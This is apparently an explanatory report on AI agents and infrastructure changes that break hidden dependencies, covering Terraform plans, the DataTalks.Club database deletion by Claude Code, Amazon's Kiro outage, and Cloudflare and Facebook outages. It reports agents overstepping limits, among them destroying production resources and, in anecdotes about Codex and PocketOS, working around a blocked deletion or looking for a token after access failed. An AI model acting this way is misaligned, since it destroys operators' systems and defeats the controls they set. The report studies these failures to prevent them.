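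The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more directly about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute therefore seems to be about which part of the company had the outage, not whether there was one.

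Excess access is the best-supported cause of the December interruption, because both sides describe it. A missing safeguard is almost as well supported, because Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Neither side mentions Kiro ignoring an instruction.

The public record doesn't show whether there was a hidden dependency. Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage but hasn't published it, and "the environment" could mean several things. If Cost Explorer itself ran there, Kiro deleted the system it was meant to repair, and its mistake was to accept the downtime or to underestimate how long rebuilding would take. If the environment contained something that Cost Explorer used while running elsewhere, Kiro may have had no sign of the connection. It's also unclear whether an engineer saw the proposed deletion before it happened.

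Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, describes the change as a "CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". CloudFormation is AWS's tool for building infrastructure from files, and it can list the resources an update would replace before the update runs. Neither Amazon's rebuttal nor the Financial Times story confirms that the change went through CloudFormation or says whether anyone checked such a list.

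## What a Terraform plan shows and omits: the DataTalks.Club deletion

CloudFormation is one of several tools for *infrastructure as code*, the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in files that a program turns into real resources. The most widely used is Terraform, made by HashiCorp. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62%. Before it acts, Terraform can print a *plan*, which lists the resources it would create, change, replace or destroy. An agent can get this list with one command, and reading it is the most obvious way to catch a destructive change in advance.

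### How Terraform works out a plan

A Terraform plan draws on three sources. The *configuration* is the set of files describing what should exist. The *state file* records which real resources belong to that configuration, for example that the block called `orders` corresponds to a particular database in an AWS account. The third source is the cloud provider, which reports the current condition of the resources listed in the state file.

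HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes the sequence. Terraform looks up the resources in the state file and brings the record up to date. It compares the record with the configuration, then proposes actions that would make the real resources match the files. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules for choosing an action:

| Situation | Planned action |
|---|---|
| The resource is in the configuration but not in the state file | Create it |
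| The resource is in the state file but not in the configuration | Destroy it |
| A setting has changed, and the provider can alter it on the existing resource | Update it in place |
| A setting has changed, and the provider cannot alter it on the existing resource | Destroy it and create a replacement |

Making a Terraform plan does not change any infrastructure. By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan and waits for approval before carrying it out, but an auto-approve option skips that step. `terraform destroy` is shorthand for running `terraform apply` in "destroy mode", which plans to remove every resource in the state file. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it for temporary infrastructure and notes that people will rarely want to use it on long-lived objects in production.

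Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources it might manage. If a database exists but the state file has no entry for it, Terraform plans to create another one. By default, Terraform stores the state file on the computer where someone ran the command. HashiCorp's *State* recommends shared remote storage instead, partly because people lose local files.

### A missing state file, and then the wrong one

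DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 it lost the database behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, adds some details.

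Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Terraform already managed the course platform, and he added the new site to the same configuration so that the two could share a private network. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate. He estimates that sharing would have saved $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev thought the state file for the course platform was in S3, AWS's file storage, but it was on his old computer. On the new laptop, Claude Code ran a plan that proposed to create about 100 resources, when he expected five or six. He was running the agent with its permission checks off, so it started applying the plan before he had registered the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates of the live infrastructure.

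He then asked Claude Code to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice when Claude Code unpacked the archive into the current Terraform folder, which replaced the laptop's state file with the one for production.

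When some of the duplicates were hard to delete, Claude Code proposed `terraform destroy`. According to the post, it reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". In the interview, Grigorev says it complained that deleting them one by one was boring. The post is probably closer to the agent's words, since he published it within two weeks of the deletion. He thought the proposal made sense and let the agent run the command. Terraform destroyed the production database, the network, the load balancers, the cluster that ran the platform and the server he used to reach it.

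Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was real. This account merges two opposite errors. Terraform first created the duplicates because the state file was missing, then deleted production because the file was back.

| Moment | Contents of the laptop's state file | What a plan showed or would have shown |
|---|---|---|
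| First deployment | Nothing | About 100 resources to create, including copies of ones that already existed |
| Start of the cleanup | The duplicates created before Grigorev stopped the run | In destroy mode, only those duplicates |
| After Claude Code unpacked the archive | The production infrastructure | In destroy mode, the production database, network, cluster and load balancers |

Claude Code ran the first of these plans, whose length alerted Grigorev. Nobody seems to have asked for the second, which would have been a safe way to do the cleanup. Terraform computed the third as part of the destroy command, but Grigorev's timeline mentions auto-approval, so Terraform would not have waited for anyone to read the plan. Running `terraform plan -destroy` first would have produced the same list without deleting anything.

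Reading that list would still have taken care, because Terraform had built the duplicates from the same files as the originals and would have used the same names for both. The signs of trouble would have been the resources' IDs and the number of entries, which would probably have been too high for the duplicates alone because Grigorev had stopped the first run partway through. The duplicates should not have been on the list at all, since the older state file had no record of them.

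The dependency was visible in this case. Claude Code had just unpacked a file that identified every production resource, and one lookup would have shown what the command was going to delete.

Grigorev had expected to restore the database from that night's automated backup, but it was gone too. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, which "can't be recovered", but manual snapshots survive. The only sign of this in a destroy plan would have been a setting called `delete_automated_backups`, listed among dozens of others.

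In another guide, AWS tells customers to contact its support team immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill. The support team found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it about a day after the deletion. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows.

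Grigorev has since moved the state file to S3 and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night a script builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. Claude Code can draft a change but no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads the plan and applies it himself.

### A one-line change that replaces a database

Suppose that the online shop keeps its database on AWS and manages it with Terraform. The finance team has a weekly revenue report, which runs in a separate AWS account and has the database's address typed into its own settings. After a security review, the agent adds one line to the configuration, `storage_encrypted = true`. AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database, so Terraform has to replace it. Shortened a little, the plan would look like this:

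```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ address           = "orders.c9x1..." -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

  # aws_lambda_function.orders_service will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_lambda_function" "orders_service" {
      ~ environment {
          ~ variables = {
              ~ "DB_HOST" = "orders.c9x1..." -> (known after apply)
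            }
        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one, and the comment "forces replacement" marks the setting that makes this necessary. The orders service appears in the plan because its configuration takes the database's address from Terraform. The new address doesn't exist yet, so Terraform prints "known after apply".

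An agent that reads this plan has enough information to stop. Engineers normally encrypt an existing database by taking a snapshot, making an encrypted copy of it, and building a new database from the copy.

The revenue report isn't in the plan because it isn't in the configuration or the state file. The nearest trace of it is probably a firewall rule that allows traffic from the finance team's account, but the plan omits that rule too because it isn't changing.

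If the agent applied the plan anyway, AWS would normally give the new database the old one's address, provided the name, account and region were the same. The report would reach the new database but fail to log in, because its username was stored in the old one.

The safer method can break the report in a way that is harder to notice. The agent might build the encrypted database under a new name, move the orders service to it, and leave the old database running as a precaution. The report would then keep reading the old database, so its revenue figures would end on the day of the move.

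Terraform users have run into this setting. In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user asks how to add encryption without losing the database. In another post, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user describes making a minor change, supposedly unrelated to the database, and getting a plan to replace the database. The only explanation the user could find in the plan was that `storage_encrypted` was changing from false to true.

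### What else a plan leaves out

An undeclared dependent such as the revenue report is one of several things that a plan can't show:

- Resources missing from the state file. As Yang and colleagues point out, Terraform can detect that someone has altered a server it manages, but it can't discover a new subnet that someone created by hand.
- Values that the provider assigns during the change, such as addresses and IDs. If a supplier accepts connections only from a list of approved addresses, nobody can check a server's new address against the list until the server exists.
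- What happens to data. The summary "1 to add, 1 to destroy" looks the same for an empty test database and for one with ten years of orders.
- What happens to traffic. Terraform describes resizing an AWS server as an update in place, although the server has to stop and restart.
- Changes that other people make after the plan. HashiCorp therefore advises checking the final plan again before applying it, even if someone reviewed an earlier one.

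Britain's Ministry of Justice has published instructions for recovering data when Terraform has replaced a database with an empty one after someone removed the `snapshot_identifier` setting. This setting names the snapshot used to build the database. Staff first connect to the database to confirm that it is empty, then find the snapshot that Terraform took before deleting the old database. A plan for this change can show the replacement, but someone has to work out that the new database will start with no data.

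Plans also don't rank changes by importance. In *tfdrift*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) made 62 changes to an AWS test environment. Eight affected security and 34 were routine capacity adjustments, but Terraform's output listed all 62 alike. A filter based on the type of resource and setting cut the list to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. (Bhagvanthakur reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%.) Such a filter could move a database replacement to the top of a long plan, but it has no information about who uses the database.

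### Previews in CloudFormation and Kubernetes

CloudFormation's equivalent of a plan, called a *change set*, marks whether each modification requires a replacement, doesn't, or might.

Changing the encryption setting can also make CloudFormation replace a database. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a customer of the hosting tool Convox was trying to release a small change to application code. The new template also changed the database's encryption setting from unset to an explicit "false". This would have made no practical difference, but CloudFormation tried to replace the database and stopped with an error only because the database had a custom name.

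In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, the `kubectl diff` command compares configuration files with the live objects of the same names and prints the lines that would change. It doesn't rely on a state file, so moving to a new laptop wouldn't make existing objects look absent. But it covers only the objects in those files. If an agent edits settings that several programs share, the diff shows the old and new values but not the programs that read them.

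### Settings that block deletion

Two settings can stop a deletion even if nobody reads the plan. The first is `prevent_destroy`, a line in the Terraform configuration that makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource. On Grigorev's database, it would have blocked the destroy command. The second is deletion protection, which is set on the database itself. While it is on, AWS rejects any request to delete the database, whether it comes from Terraform, the command-line tool or the web console.

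Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting has no effect on other tools. Claude Code had been deleting resources with AWS's command-line tool shortly before it turned to Terraform, and the setting would not have stopped it from deleting the database that way. Terraform also doesn't save the setting in the state file, so removing the whole block that describes a database removes the protection too, and the next apply destroys the database, as HashiCorp warns. An agent could remove that block while tidying up configuration that looks unused.

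Deletion protection blocks more ways of deleting a database, but it's easy to turn off. According to AWS, it is on by default for databases created in the web console, and anyone with permission to modify a database can turn it off without an outage. For databases created with Terraform, it's off unless the configuration turns it on. It would probably have saved Grigorev's data but not the service, because Terraform could still have destroyed the load balancers and the cluster.

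An agent might also work around a block. In the interview, Grigorev recalls a social-media post about OpenAI's Codex, which was blocked from running a file-deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it's consistent with the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent looked for a token when its own access failed.

Both settings can block legitimate work. The forum user who wanted to encrypt a database had turned on both, which protected the data but left no way to make the change through Terraform. HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly for this reason. Neither setting protects systems that depend on the database from changes that leave it in place. An agent could still stop the revenue report by changing a password or closing the firewall to the finance team's account.

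### Experiments with drift

*Drift* is any difference between real infrastructure and the files meant to describe it. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found that engineers often cause it on purpose, for example when they fix an outage by hand because editing the configuration would take too long.

A Terraform plan proposes to undo drift, meaning changes made to managed resources outside Terraform. If a shop engineer added the firewall rule for the revenue report by hand, and Terraform manages that firewall's full list of rules, the next plan would propose removing the rule. An agent working on an unrelated task might mistake the removal for routine cleanup, apply the plan, and cut off the report.

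Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that updates the Terraform configuration to match the real infrastructure. It starts with AWS's log of requests, which covers changes made outside Terraform. It discards requests that only read information, then uses a language model to label the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. It removes steps that undo each other, and an agent then edits the configuration. The agent has a tool that lists only the resources that drifted and where they appear in the files, another that makes it review its own edits, and notes from earlier successful runs.

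The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the changes from AWS's operating instructions and applied them from a separate workspace, so the original state file had no record of them. A repair counted as correct if the final plan contained no actions except importing the new resources into the state file. The baseline was a general agent that could edit files and run shell commands, including `terraform plan`. Both systems used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

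| | Baseline agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |

The baseline did worse partly because it relied on raw plan output. Long plans filled its context window, and summarising them lost useful details. Sometimes it concluded that applying the old configuration would fix the drift, which would have undone the engineer's change. On one project with 61 cases, removing the tool that listed drifted resources reduced NSync's three-attempt score from 98% to 60%, close to the baseline's 57%. A newer model might handle long plans better, but the plans would still be misleading, because a plan always lists the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the files.

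NSync treats every change it finds as intentional, so it would write mistakes into the configuration too. It also wouldn't find the revenue report, because Amazon's log records requests to AWS, such as creating a database, but not the queries that programs send to the database itself. The log does include reads for some services, which could help identify dependents, but NSync discards them.

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) deals with tools that run without an error but return the wrong information. It divides the work between two agents. One chooses what to verify and interprets the results, and the other writes and runs the commands. The first agent can't reach a conclusion until a set number (*K*) of different commands have checked the same property.

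RIVA is designed to detect drift, but it was tested on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in running services. Both RIVA and an ordinary single agent used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, either the tool for reading logs or the tool for reading performance measurements returned an empty result. With *K* set to 2, RIVA succeeded on 43.8% of tasks when the tools worked, compared with 28.0% for the single agent. When a tool was faulty, RIVA succeeded on 50.0% and the single agent on 27.3%.

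RIVA did better with a faulty tool than without one, and the fault barely affected the single agent, so these averages are a poor measure of resistance to bad information. They are better evidence for requiring a second check. With *K* set to 1, which required only one check, RIVA scored 27.7% with working tools, no better than the single agent. That version divided the work in the same way, though Abuzakuk and colleagues credit the division for most of the improvement. With *K* set to 3, RIVA scored zero, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same thing and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

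A similar error occurred on Grigorev's laptop, where Terraform had an empty state file and operated as if nothing existed. Listing the databases directly through AWS would have been the second check.

No published study appears to have compared agents with and without plan output on the same changes. The NSync experiment comes closest, but its baseline could run `terraform plan` at any time, and the task was to update files, not to avoid breaking a live system.

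Other researchers use plans to grade code that models write. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a small Gemini model tried to fix security problems in Terraform files. It removed the targeted warning in 83.3% of 96 cases, but Terraform could produce a plan from only 39.6% of the repaired files. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 346 of 413 planning failures happened because a required variable had no value. A file can pass the tests in either paper and still describe a change that deletes a database.

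*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) shows how easily an agent can make such a change. In a small preliminary test, agents had to switch a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider can reclaim. This required deleting the machine and creating another. The agent that used Terraform did best because it only had to edit one setting and Terraform handled the rest. When the edit is this small, the plan may be the only place where the deletion is visible before it happens.

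## Routine configuration changes that caused large outages: Cloudflare and Facebook

Configuration means the settings and data files that control a program without changing its code. At a large company, one configuration change can reach thousands of machines and may break programs run by teams that didn't know about it. Routine changes caused major outages at Facebook in October 2021 and at Cloudflare in November 2025 and February 2026. People and ordinary automation made these changes, not AI agents, but both companies published accounts detailed enough to trace how each failure spread between components.

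### The bot-detection file that grew too large

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, most of that traffic stopped. The company called it its worst outage since 2019 and traced it to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025).

Engineers deployed the change at 11:05 UTC to a cluster of servers running a database program called ClickHouse, which splits large tables across the servers. Users query a combined table in a database named `default`, and ClickHouse collects the rows from underlying tables in a database named `r0`. Users could already read the underlying tables indirectly. The change made this access explicit, so that ClickHouse could apply limits to each user separately and one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others.

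The change also made the underlying tables visible in ClickHouse's own lists of tables and columns. One program used such a list to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores each request on whether a person or a program sent it. The file contained the model's *features*, the traits of a request that it takes into account. Slightly shortened, the program's query was:

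```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query didn't specify a database. It had returned each column once, but after the change it also returned the matching columns in `r0`, and the file doubled in size.

Cloudflare sent this file to every machine in its network. The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file exceeded the 200-feature limit, though the published figures don't fully explain how, since doubling 60 gives only 120. The code that loaded the file couldn't handle the error, so the newer version of the proxy crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots could have blocked real visitors.

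Each step relied on something that had always been true:

| Step | What its designers took for granted |
|---|---|
| Listing the columns | The query would return columns only from `default` |
| Sending out the file | A file that Cloudflare had generated itself was safe to load |
| Loading the file | It would never contain more than 200 features |
| Handling requests | The bot detector would always work, so traffic didn't need a way past it |

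Cloudflare acknowledges the first assumption, and the others can be inferred from the repairs it announced. The first is also an example of Hyrum's law, because a program had come to depend on `r0` staying out of the list even though nobody had promised that it would.

At first the fault came and went, because the program rebuilt the file every five minutes while engineers were gradually updating the database cluster. The whole network got a bad file whenever the query ran on an updated server, and recovered when the query ran on a server not yet updated and produced a good file. Eventually every server in the cluster produced bad files, and the errors became constant.

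An internal fault doesn't usually behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and this made an attack look more likely. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but the team first investigated a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the proxy. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had sent out an older, working file by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, puts the main disruption at about two hours and ten minutes, but the post-mortem's timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the working file.

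A dependency graph might have shown that the bot detector got its file from ClickHouse, although Su and colleagues considered database reads the links that extraction programs are most likely to miss. Even a complete graph would have listed everything that read the database without identifying the one query that would return duplicates after the permission change. A plan for that change would have shown the new access to `r0` but not the bot detector.

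A text search would have been more useful, because the query contains the words `system.columns`. Anyone able to search all of Cloudflare's code could have found it if they had thought to look for programs that read ClickHouse's column lists. Someone with access only to the database's settings did not have this information.

### Facebook's disconnected data centres

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over the backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers regularly take parts of it offline for repairs. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity. According to Facebook (2021), the command shut down every connection in the backbone. The company's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

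A safety feature caused the next failure. Facebook ran servers for DNS, the system that translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, at smaller sites around the world. Each site announced its location using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If a site's DNS servers couldn't contact the data centres, the servers withdrew the announcement, because this normally meant the site had a bad connection. That is sensible when one site has a problem and the others can take over. But the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew its announcement at once, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

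Facebook's engineers then found that their means of recovery relied on the same network. They couldn't reach the data centres in the usual way, and the separate emergency connection was down too. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing outages needed DNS. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to alter. The outage lasted about six hours, according to a later conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

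Restarting everything at once could have caused new crashes and a dangerous jump in power use, since individual data centres were drawing tens of megawatts less than usual. Facebook had practised for this kind of restart in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

A dependency graph would have helped more in Facebook's case than in Cloudflare's, provided that it covered networks and emergency tools as well as software. It would have shown that the repair tools depended on DNS, which depended on the sites' connections to the data centres, which in turn depended on the backbone. Facebook's engineers had built each of these links deliberately, but together they formed a loop, because repairing the backbone required tools that needed the backbone to work. Software can find such loops in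 a graph automatically.

A plan listing the connections that the command would close should have been enough to stop it. The audit tool presumably assessed the command in a similar way, but outsiders can't tell why it failed. Communications of the ACM reported that the command, the tool and the bug remained unidentified, and that Facebook declined to add to its post. The title of Richard's talk refers to "draining" a router, which means moving traffic off it before working on it, so the command may have applied to every router an operation that is harmless on one.

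### The cleanup task that removed addresses in use

Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them through BGP. When a customer wanted to stop using this service, a Cloudflare employee removed the prefix by hand. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare set out to automate risky manual steps like this one. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the automation that replaced this step caused the next outage.

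The new task regularly queried an internal API for the prefixes awaiting deletion, then deleted whatever the API returned. Its request ended in `?pending_delete`, with no value after the name. The API returned the deletion list only if `pending_delete` had a value, as in `pending_delete=true`. Without one, it returned every customer prefix. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) called this a "vicious logic bug". The bug is easy to miss because the request looks right and produces a valid reply.

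The task started at 17:56 UTC and worked through the list until an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, roughly a quarter. Services that used those addresses became unreachable. The post gives the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline ends at 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes after the first withdrawals.

Recovery took longest where the task had also deleted "service bindings", the records of which Cloudflare products use each prefix. Customers who had lost only the announcement could switch it back on in Cloudflare's dashboard. That didn't work for about 300 prefixes, which engineers restored by sending a configuration update to every machine at the edge of the network. Laravel (2026), whose hosting platform relied on Cloudflare, reported that its applications and databases kept working throughout but nobody could reach them.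 The dashboard repair failed for Laravel too, because its prefixes were stuck in a "Withdrawn" state.

The dependents in this case were on record, because the bindings amounted to a small dependency graph. A rule against removing any prefix with active bindings would have protected those customers, though departing customers would have had to remove their bindings first. A dry run would also have revealed the problem, by listing 4,306 prefixes for deletion when the right number was presumably a handful. But nobody reads the output of a routine cleanup job each time it runs, so the check would have to be automatic. Cloudflare said it would build one, a "circuit breaker" that halts changes when they happen too quickly or too widely.

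The company's tests had covered a customer removing a prefix, but not a background task doing so without instructions from a customer.

### Why configuration spreads faster than code

Cloudflare releases new code through a *staged rollout*, which it calls "health-mediated deployment". The code first handles traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Each team decides in advance which measurements count as failure, how long to wait at each stage and how to undo the release. If the measurements look bad, the system automatically restores the old version.

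Until 2026 most of Cloudflare's configuration skipped these stages. A system called Quicksilver delivered a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. This speed was useful because a customer under attack wants a new blocking rule to work immediately, and the bot detector needs fresh data as bots change their tactics. A new setting can make a program run code that it has never run before, but engineers tend to see it as only a new value for software they have already tested.

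Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 involved both methods. While protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, engineers used a staged rollout to increase the amount of each request that the proxy could inspect. They then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. Turning the tool off seemed harmless because it had no effect on customers, so they did it through the fast configuration system, which applied the change everywhere at once. As Cloudflare (2025) explained, this triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years, and websites accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Engineers had often used the same off switch, but never on this type of rule.

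### How staged rollout limits harm

A staged rollout can help even when nobody knows what depends on a change, because it exposes the dependency by breaking it on a small scale first. Suppose a bad setting breaks every request it affects, and monitoring takes five minutes to detect and reverse it. If the setting reaches the whole network immediately, the result is five minutes of total outage. If it first goes to 1% of traffic, that 1% still fails for the full five minutes, but the overall damage is equivalent to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 minutes of total outage, a hundredth as much.

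A staged rollout works only if the stages cover the component that fails. Cloudflare's permission change in November was already gradual, but only across the database servers. The database was healthy, but each bad file it produced went to the whole network. Engineers needed to stage the release of the file as well.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that bundles configuration changes and releases them in stages. It had also changed how its software handles bad input. If the bot detector can't read a new file, it keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the proxy lets traffic through without a bot score. According to the company, the same faulty file would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic. The fallbacks are at least as valuable as the staging, since they would work even if a bad file got past every stage.

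At Facebook, closing the connections in one region first would have limited the damage, if the command allowed it. It probably wouldn't have revealed the DNS problem, because the DNS servers withdrew their routes only when they lost contact with the data centres, and most would have stayed in contact.

The February cleanup task happened to run slowly, deleting about 22 prefixes a minute. At that pace it would have removed all of the customers' prefixes in a little over three hours. Because it was slow, three-quarters of them were still in place when a person stopped it after 50 minutes. It ran that long because nothing was measuring its effects and could stop it automatically.

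A staged rollout can also finish before the fault appears. In June 2025 a large part of Google Cloud failed because of code that had already passed a region-by-region release. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. When someone later added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the bug behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had also run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

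Watching for errors for an hour after lowering the database's time limit wouldn't have helped the online shop's agent either, because the invoice script runs only at night.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staging doesn't make much sense for smaller companies, because it slows down development and its benefits are hard to see when it works. A small company may also be unable to stage a change. The online shop has only one database and one invoice script, so it can't try a column rename on 1% of them.

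### Failures between systems that each work

The best counts of such failures come from earlier work, including *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied "cross-system interaction failures", in which each system follows its own specification but the two handle something they exchange in incompatible ways. These exclude cases where one system goes down and another can't handle the outage.

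The researchers read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud businesses and put 11 of them, or 20%, in this category. The 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services that relied on the failed one. Cloud companies generally publish reports only on their most severe incidents, so the 20% applies to those rather than to outages in general. It is also a rough figure, because many of the reports gave few details.

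One of the 11 resembles Cloudflare's February outage. Google had removed a monitor from its user-ID system, and the monitor then reported zero resource use for that system. The program that set resource limits treated the zero as a forecast of demand and cut the system's allowance, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail. In both cases, a program treated a blank or zero as meaningful when it only reflected something missing.

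Because companies' reports rarely describe the code, Tang and colleagues also examined 120 failures among seven open-source data systems that companies often run together. They attributed 61 to data exchange, 39 to configuration and monitoring, and 20 to coordination, such as one system asking another for computing resources. Thirty of the 39 involved configuration, and in 18 of those a system had silently ignored or overwritten a setting that another relied on. Checking each setting on its own would not catch this, because the settings were valid.

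Tests rarely covered these connections. Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, a widely used data-processing program, ran it with another system it depended on. When the researchers tested Spark with Hive, which stores data for it, they found 15 inconsistencies, including values that one interface could write but another couldn't read.

The repairs were often narrow. Of the 115 failures with a code fix, 46 were fixed only by adding a check or improving error handling. In one, the storage system HDFS reported a size of −1 for compressed files, and Spark rejected negative sizes. Developers changed Spark to accept −1, but any other program that read the same files could still fail in the same way.

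In 89 of the 120 cases, something crashed or stopped. Only three of the data failures produced wrong results, but the study probably undercounted these because it relied on problems users had noticed and excluded those rated minor. Users are less likely to notice and report incorrect sales figures on a dashboard than a blank screen.

Cloudflare's November outage only partly fits the study's definition. ClickHouse returned an accurate list, but the program that built the file was written for a list with different contents, which is a mismatch between working systems. The proxy's crash, however, was an ordinary defect.

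Some of the same researchers have continued this work. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) argued that as companies divide software into smaller services, each service becomes simpler but the interactions between services multiply. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) inject faults and link the ways those faults spread, to look for failures that spread between components and then sustain themselves.

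### When an agent makes the change

An agent that changed ClickHouse's permissions would have had the same difficulty seeing the risk as Cloudflare's engineers, because the evidence was in another team's code. The same protections, such as a proxy that keeps its last good file, would also work whether a person, a script or an agent produced the bad one.

An agent may behave differently from a script once something looks wrong. The cleanup task would have deleted all 4,306 prefixes if nobody had stopped it. An agent given the same job might have noticed that the list contained every customer, but that isn't certain, since Grigorev's agent began applying a plan that was far too long. Agents also sometimes work around obstacles, as one did at PocketOS, so a limit on hourly prefix deletions is safer if the API enforces it than if it appears only in the agent's instructions.

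Cloudflare already uses AI to look for such faults. After the outages, it wrote down its engineering rules, including a ban on the shortcut that crashed the proxy, and AI reviewers now check all of its code against them. Cloudflare says these rules would have blocked the code behind both the November and December outages. That is plausible, but Cloudflare wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong, so this is weak evidence that the reviewers will catch the next unstated assumption.

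Recovery may be harder for an agent than for a person. Facebook's engineers could drive to a data centre when the network was down. An agent needs a connection to the model that runs it and to the machines it is repairing, and if its own change cuts either one, it can't undo the change. Cloudflare prepared its staff for a similar problem by creating backup ways to log in to 18 important services and rehearsing their use with more than 200 people in April 2026. An agent with permission to change a network would need at least an automatic reversal, set up beforehand, that takes effect unless someone confirms the network still works.

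## Upgrades that pass local checks: DepBench and recent outages

Cloudflare and Facebook caused their outages by changing their own systems, whereas a package upgrade brings in changes that someone else made. A *package* is a bundle of reusable code that a project downloads. The project lists the packages it needs, with their versions, in a file called a manifest. Upgrading a package can be as simple as editing one version number, but it can break the project even though none of the project's own code has changed.

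Here, the project depends on the package. The package's maintainers can't see most of the code that uses it, so the dependency is hidden from them. An agent upgrading the package in the project can see the project's code. But other systems may depend on the project, such as the sales dashboard in the online shop, and the agent may have no access to them.

### How an upgrade breaks code that did not change

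Sometimes a function disappears or moves. The JavaScript package glob finds files whose names match a pattern, and its maintainers changed how other programs call it between versions 8 and 10. *Update from Hell* uses the example of js-wacz, a tool for packaging web archives, which had to change both the line that loads glob and the line that calls it:

```
// with glob 8
import glob from 'glob'
glob.sync(path)

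// with glob 10
import { globSync } from 'glob'
globSync(path)
```

Without these edits js-wacz breaks, because the new version no longer offers the function under its old name.

Maintainers may also keep a function but change the type of data it accepts or returns. GitLab's package for the Go language switched its ID numbers from the type `int` to `int64`. Go won't compile code that mixes the two, so a programmer usually finds out quickly.

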